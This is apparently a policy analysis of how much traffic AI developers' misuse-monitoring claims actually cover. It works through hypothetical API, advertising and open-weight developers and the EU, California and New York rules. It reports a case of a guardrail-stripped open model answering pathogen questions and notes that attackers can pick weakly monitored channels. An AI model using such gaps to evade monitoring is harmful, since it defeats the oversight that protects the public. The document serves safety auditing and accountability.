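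The claim doesn't include a share of traffic, and outsiders can't calculate one. The share Anthropic can't study could be smaller or larger than the 48% of revenue that came through cloud companies, because Anthropic handles the data for some of those sales itself, while some of its direct customers have zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic and its cloud partners already count requests for billing, so a table of those counts by channel and retention terms would show how large that share is. The claim could be true even if the share is large, because a developer can improve its classifiers by studying only part of its traffic.

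OpenAI similarly claims in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that it detects misuse with classifiers, rules, and manual and automated analysis. That answer doesn't give a share of traffic either.

### A claim that holds for 60% of traffic

The hypothetical developer has searchable records for 45% of its requests. Suppose half of its ZDR traffic, another 15% of the total, moves to customer-held storage with automated scans. Cross-session monitoring now covers 60% of traffic, and the developer's system card says "we monitor our models for patterns of misuse". A more accurate statement would be:

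> From September to November 2026, we looked for patterns across requests in 60% of our traffic. For 45% of all traffic, our staff could search 30 days of records. For another 15%, automated scans ran in customers' own storage and sent us alerts without the text. Cloud companies hold the records for another 25%, and we don't know what their reviews found. For the last 15%, classifiers checked each request once, and we kept only their flags.

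The developer also needs to say that it counted requests rather than customers. One AI agent can send thousands of requests for a single task, so 60% of requests might come from 30% of customers.

The chance of catching an attacker depends on how well the monitoring works and which channels attackers use, as well as on coverage. If monitoring has 60% coverage and catches half of the attackers it covers, it catches 30% of all attackers, assuming they are spread evenly. They probably aren't, since an attacker can read the retention terms and choose a channel with less monitoring. But the developer may approve zero data retention (ZDR) customers one by one, which would keep many attackers out of that channel.

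An auditor could measure how often a developer's monitoring catches a known attack by imitating that attack from test accounts in every channel, with the developer's permission but without its investigators' knowledge. If the monitoring caught all 30 test accounts in a channel, the auditor could be about 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of such attacks there, since at a 90% catch rate the chance of catching all 30 is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The monitoring might still miss a new kind of attack.

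The developer could close part of the gap by requiring 30 days' retention from its remaining ZDR customers, who bring in $1.5 billion a year. If a third of them left, the net cost would be $300 million a year. Requiring an opaque identifier for each end user would be much cheaper and would help trace flags even where nobody keeps the prompts.

### Two other developers

Suppose a second company earns $12 billion a year from advertising in a free assistant, which it runs in its own data centres. It can see every conversation, so a claim that it monitors use would hold for nearly all its traffic. Its claim that it bans people who use the assistant to cause harm is weaker, because it needs to know who they are to keep them out. If 20% of conversations come from people who haven't logged in and 70% from accounts with only an email address, the company can reliably ban the people behind at most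 the other 10%. It can also block devices and internet addresses, but that mainly stops careless people.

This company could interrupt long conversations with distressed users. If that reduced total use by 3%, it would lose about $360 million a year in advertising revenue, before any savings on inference. It could also stop showing advertisements in conversations that a classifier flags as a crisis. If the classifier flags one conversation in 1,000, this would cost about $12 million a year and remove one reason to prolong those conversations.

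The third developer, a laboratory that earns $100 million a year and publishes its models' weights, reports that its newest model refuses 99% of requests for help with biological weapons. This is true of the model it tested, but the laboratory can't fix copies that others have downloaded and retrained. MacCarthy describes how Andrew Yoon, of the non-profit CivAI, asked a Chinese open model whose guardrails had been removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The model answered, although that alone doesn't show the answer would have worked.

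The laboratory's own hosted service handles 10 million requests a day, and other hosts report 40 million. Nobody counts private use, so the laboratory can say only that it controls at most 20% of all requests.

| | API company | Advertising company | Open-weight laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Monitors for patterns of misuse | Bans people who cause harm | Model refuses 99% of bioweapon requests |
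| Power needed | Seeing use | Knowing the user | Repairing the model |
| Where it is missing | Cloud resellers; ordinary ZDR | Use without a login; accounts with only an email address | Every downloaded copy |
| Replacement | Resellers' reviews; flags on single requests | Blocks on devices and addresses | Hosts' own filters, if any |
| Share of traffic affected | 40% | At least 90% | At least 80% |
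| Evidence that would settle it | Request counts by channel; test accounts | How many of 100 banned testers return within a day | Outside retraining on budgets of $100 and $10,000 |
| Impossible safeguard | Searching deleted ZDR prompts for a newly discovered attack | Permanently banning someone who can open new free accounts | Recalling downloaded weights |
| Possible but costly | 30-day retention for remaining ZDR customers: $300 million a year | Interrupting long conversations: $360 million a year | Training the model again on filtered data: $50 million |
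| Cheap but unused | An opaque identifier for each end user | No advertisements in crisis conversations | Asking hosts to run a free classifier and report how much it flags |

### What European law expects

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* (April 2026 version) says that providers must document the model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, must also test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Commission can enforce these duties with fines from 2 August 2026, although providers of models on the market before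 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence may be exempt from the documentation duties and from appointing a representative in the EU. It still needs a copyright policy and a training summary, and it loses the exemption if the model has systemic risk or if it charges for commercial use. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, collecting personal data from people who want access also counts as payment, unless the provider does so strictly for security. The provider could therefore check downloaders' identities for security without losing the exemption.

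People who modify someone else's model rarely take on a provider's duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, they do so only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original, and even then they have to document only their own changes. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered biology models on about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training used, and would have needed roughly 600 times as many to reach a third. Someone who strips out a model's refusals will almost always stay below the threshold and so have none of a provider's duties, and the original provider can't see what they did.

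Providers can show that they meet the Act's requirements by following a voluntary Code of Practice. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the full text. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign the Code should keep gathering information about models with systemic risk after release. If they build products on their own model, they must monitor it in those products. The suggested methods include privacy-preserving logs, bug bounties, and searches of known malware and public forums. A laboratory that publishes weights can use several of these methods without seeing users' prompts.

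The Code also calls for safeguards that suit how a company distributes its model and that can withstand attacks such as fine-tuning. The laboratory would struggle to meet that standard with refusal training alone. Signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. These evaluations are probably the best source of evidence the Code offers an assessor.

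### California and New York

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so summaries of the first version may be out of date.

The California and New York laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and put extra duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If the laboratory's model crossed the 10²⁶ threshold, the laboratory would have to publish a basic report on the model and report critical safety incidents, but it wouldn't have to publish a safety framework. Neither law exempts open-weight models. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September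 2025* (2025), defines deployment to include making a model available for copying or modification, and New York's law uses the same definition.

Both laws focus on catastrophes, such as an AI-assisted attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. They exclude risks from lawful activity by the federal government, which probably covers much of what the Pentagon does with a model. They also exclude information that the public can already get from a source other than a foundation model, so a laboratory can't dismiss a danger just because a rival's open model gives the same instructions.

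Neither law sets a minimum share of use that a developer must monitor. But large developers must follow their own published frameworks, and no frontier developer may make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. The hypothetical developer could break this rule by implying that it searched all its traffic for work on biological weapons when it searched only 60%. Both laws excuse reasonable statements made in good faith, but a company that has measured how much of its traffic it searches would find that defence harder to use.

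The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The hypothetical developer earns $1 million in about 53 minutes, so it may worry more about bad publicity. New York could still enforce the act actively. Its attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that an Illinois law will add independent safety audits from the start of 2027. Auditors could ask for the traffic counts that system cards leave out.

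An assessor should also check which document a promise comes from. Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53 and calls its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Breaking a promise in the framework could violate SB 53, which requires Anthropic to follow it. A broken promise in the policy would be harder to act on unless it made one of Anthropic's statements misleading.

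### Duties that assume the developer can see

The deadlines for reporting incidents all depend on what the developer knows.

| Rules | Deadline | When it starts |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
| New York | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved |

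Suppose a criminal uses the hypothetical developer's model through a cloud company to shut down a power grid. The EU Code gives the developer two days to report this after learning of the model's role, but it might not learn of it until a journalist calls months later, or it might never find out. The developer therefore has a reason not to monitor how its model is used, because the less it sees, the fewer incidents it has to report.

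The Code reduces this problem by asking signatories to check police reports, news and research, and to tell customers and other outsiders how to report incidents. California and New York will also accept reports from the public. A developer can go further by requiring its cloud partners to tell it about serious incidents within a day.

Under the Code, a developer that learns of an incident should analyse its cause, including the inputs and outputs involved. The developer will have neither if the attacker used a downloaded copy, and probably neither under ZDR unless a classifier flagged the session. The Code allows for this, since signatories need only provide information to the best of their knowledge. It also lists recall as one response to an unacceptable risk, but nobody can recall published weights. For those, the developer has to rely on the Code's rule that a model may be released only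 if its risks are acceptable, with a safety margin.

### Limits on keeping data

Under the Code, companies should keep their records of serious incidents for at least five years, but other EU law takes priority, most importantly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Under the GDPR, a company may collect only the personal data it needs for its purpose, and keep it only as long as that purpose requires. The GDPR sets no specific time limit for keeping AI prompts, so a developer has to justify the period it chooses.

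Keeping data for five years is easier to justify for the file on one attack than for everyone's prompts. A developer that kept prompts for 90 days instead of 30 would catch more of the attackers who work slowly. But it would hold three times as much text about innocent people and have to explain why summaries or scores weren't enough. Summaries and scores can also be personal data if they relate to an identifiable person.

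When a bank sends its customers' data to an AI developer, the bank usually remains responsible for deciding how to use the data, and the developer acts on the bank's instructions. If the developer keeps the prompts for its own safety investigations, it may become legally responsible for that use. Health data has stricter rules. A hospital may therefore have a sound legal reason to demand zero data retention, so an assessor shouldn't treat every short retention period as carelessness.

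Privacy law doesn't generally prevent a developer from checking requests as they arrive or scanning records in the customer's storage, so it isn't a complete excuse for not monitoring use. A developer can also preserve the relevant records as soon as it suspects an incident. If it deletes prompts after 30 days and starts investigating 45 days after the incident, the best evidence will already be gone.

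### Common failures

Developers sometimes sell a different configuration from the one they tested. As with Fable 5.1, results from a developer's own app may not apply to products that customers build on its API. Anthropic gives eligible outside evaluators zero data retention (ZDR) to protect their work, but a test without stored prompts can't show whether cross-session monitoring would have detected the evaluators' activity. The EU Code asks companies to tell regulators how safeguards differ between versions of a model, and customers would benefit from the same information.

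Another mistake is to count a contract term, such as Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance, as a technical control. An assessor can ask the developer what would happen in the first hour after a customer broke the term. If nothing would happen until someone reported the breach, the term belongs in the inventory as a contract right, with a note on who would report it to the developer.

The percentage of customers a rule covers can hide exceptions for large customers. Suppose the hypothetical developer exempts five of its 300,000 business customers from retention. It could truthfully say that the rule covers more than 99.99% of customers. But those five could bring in about a quarter of its revenue, as Anthropic's five largest customers do. The developer should report the share of traffic that is exempt, even if it keeps the customers' names private.

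Finally, developers report how much misuse they caught without saying how much use they monitored. If the hypothetical developer bans 450 accounts while monitoring 45% of its traffic, and 600 after extending monitoring to 60%, the wider monitoring could account for the entire increase. Readers who don't know that monitoring expanded might mistake the increase for a wave of new attacks.
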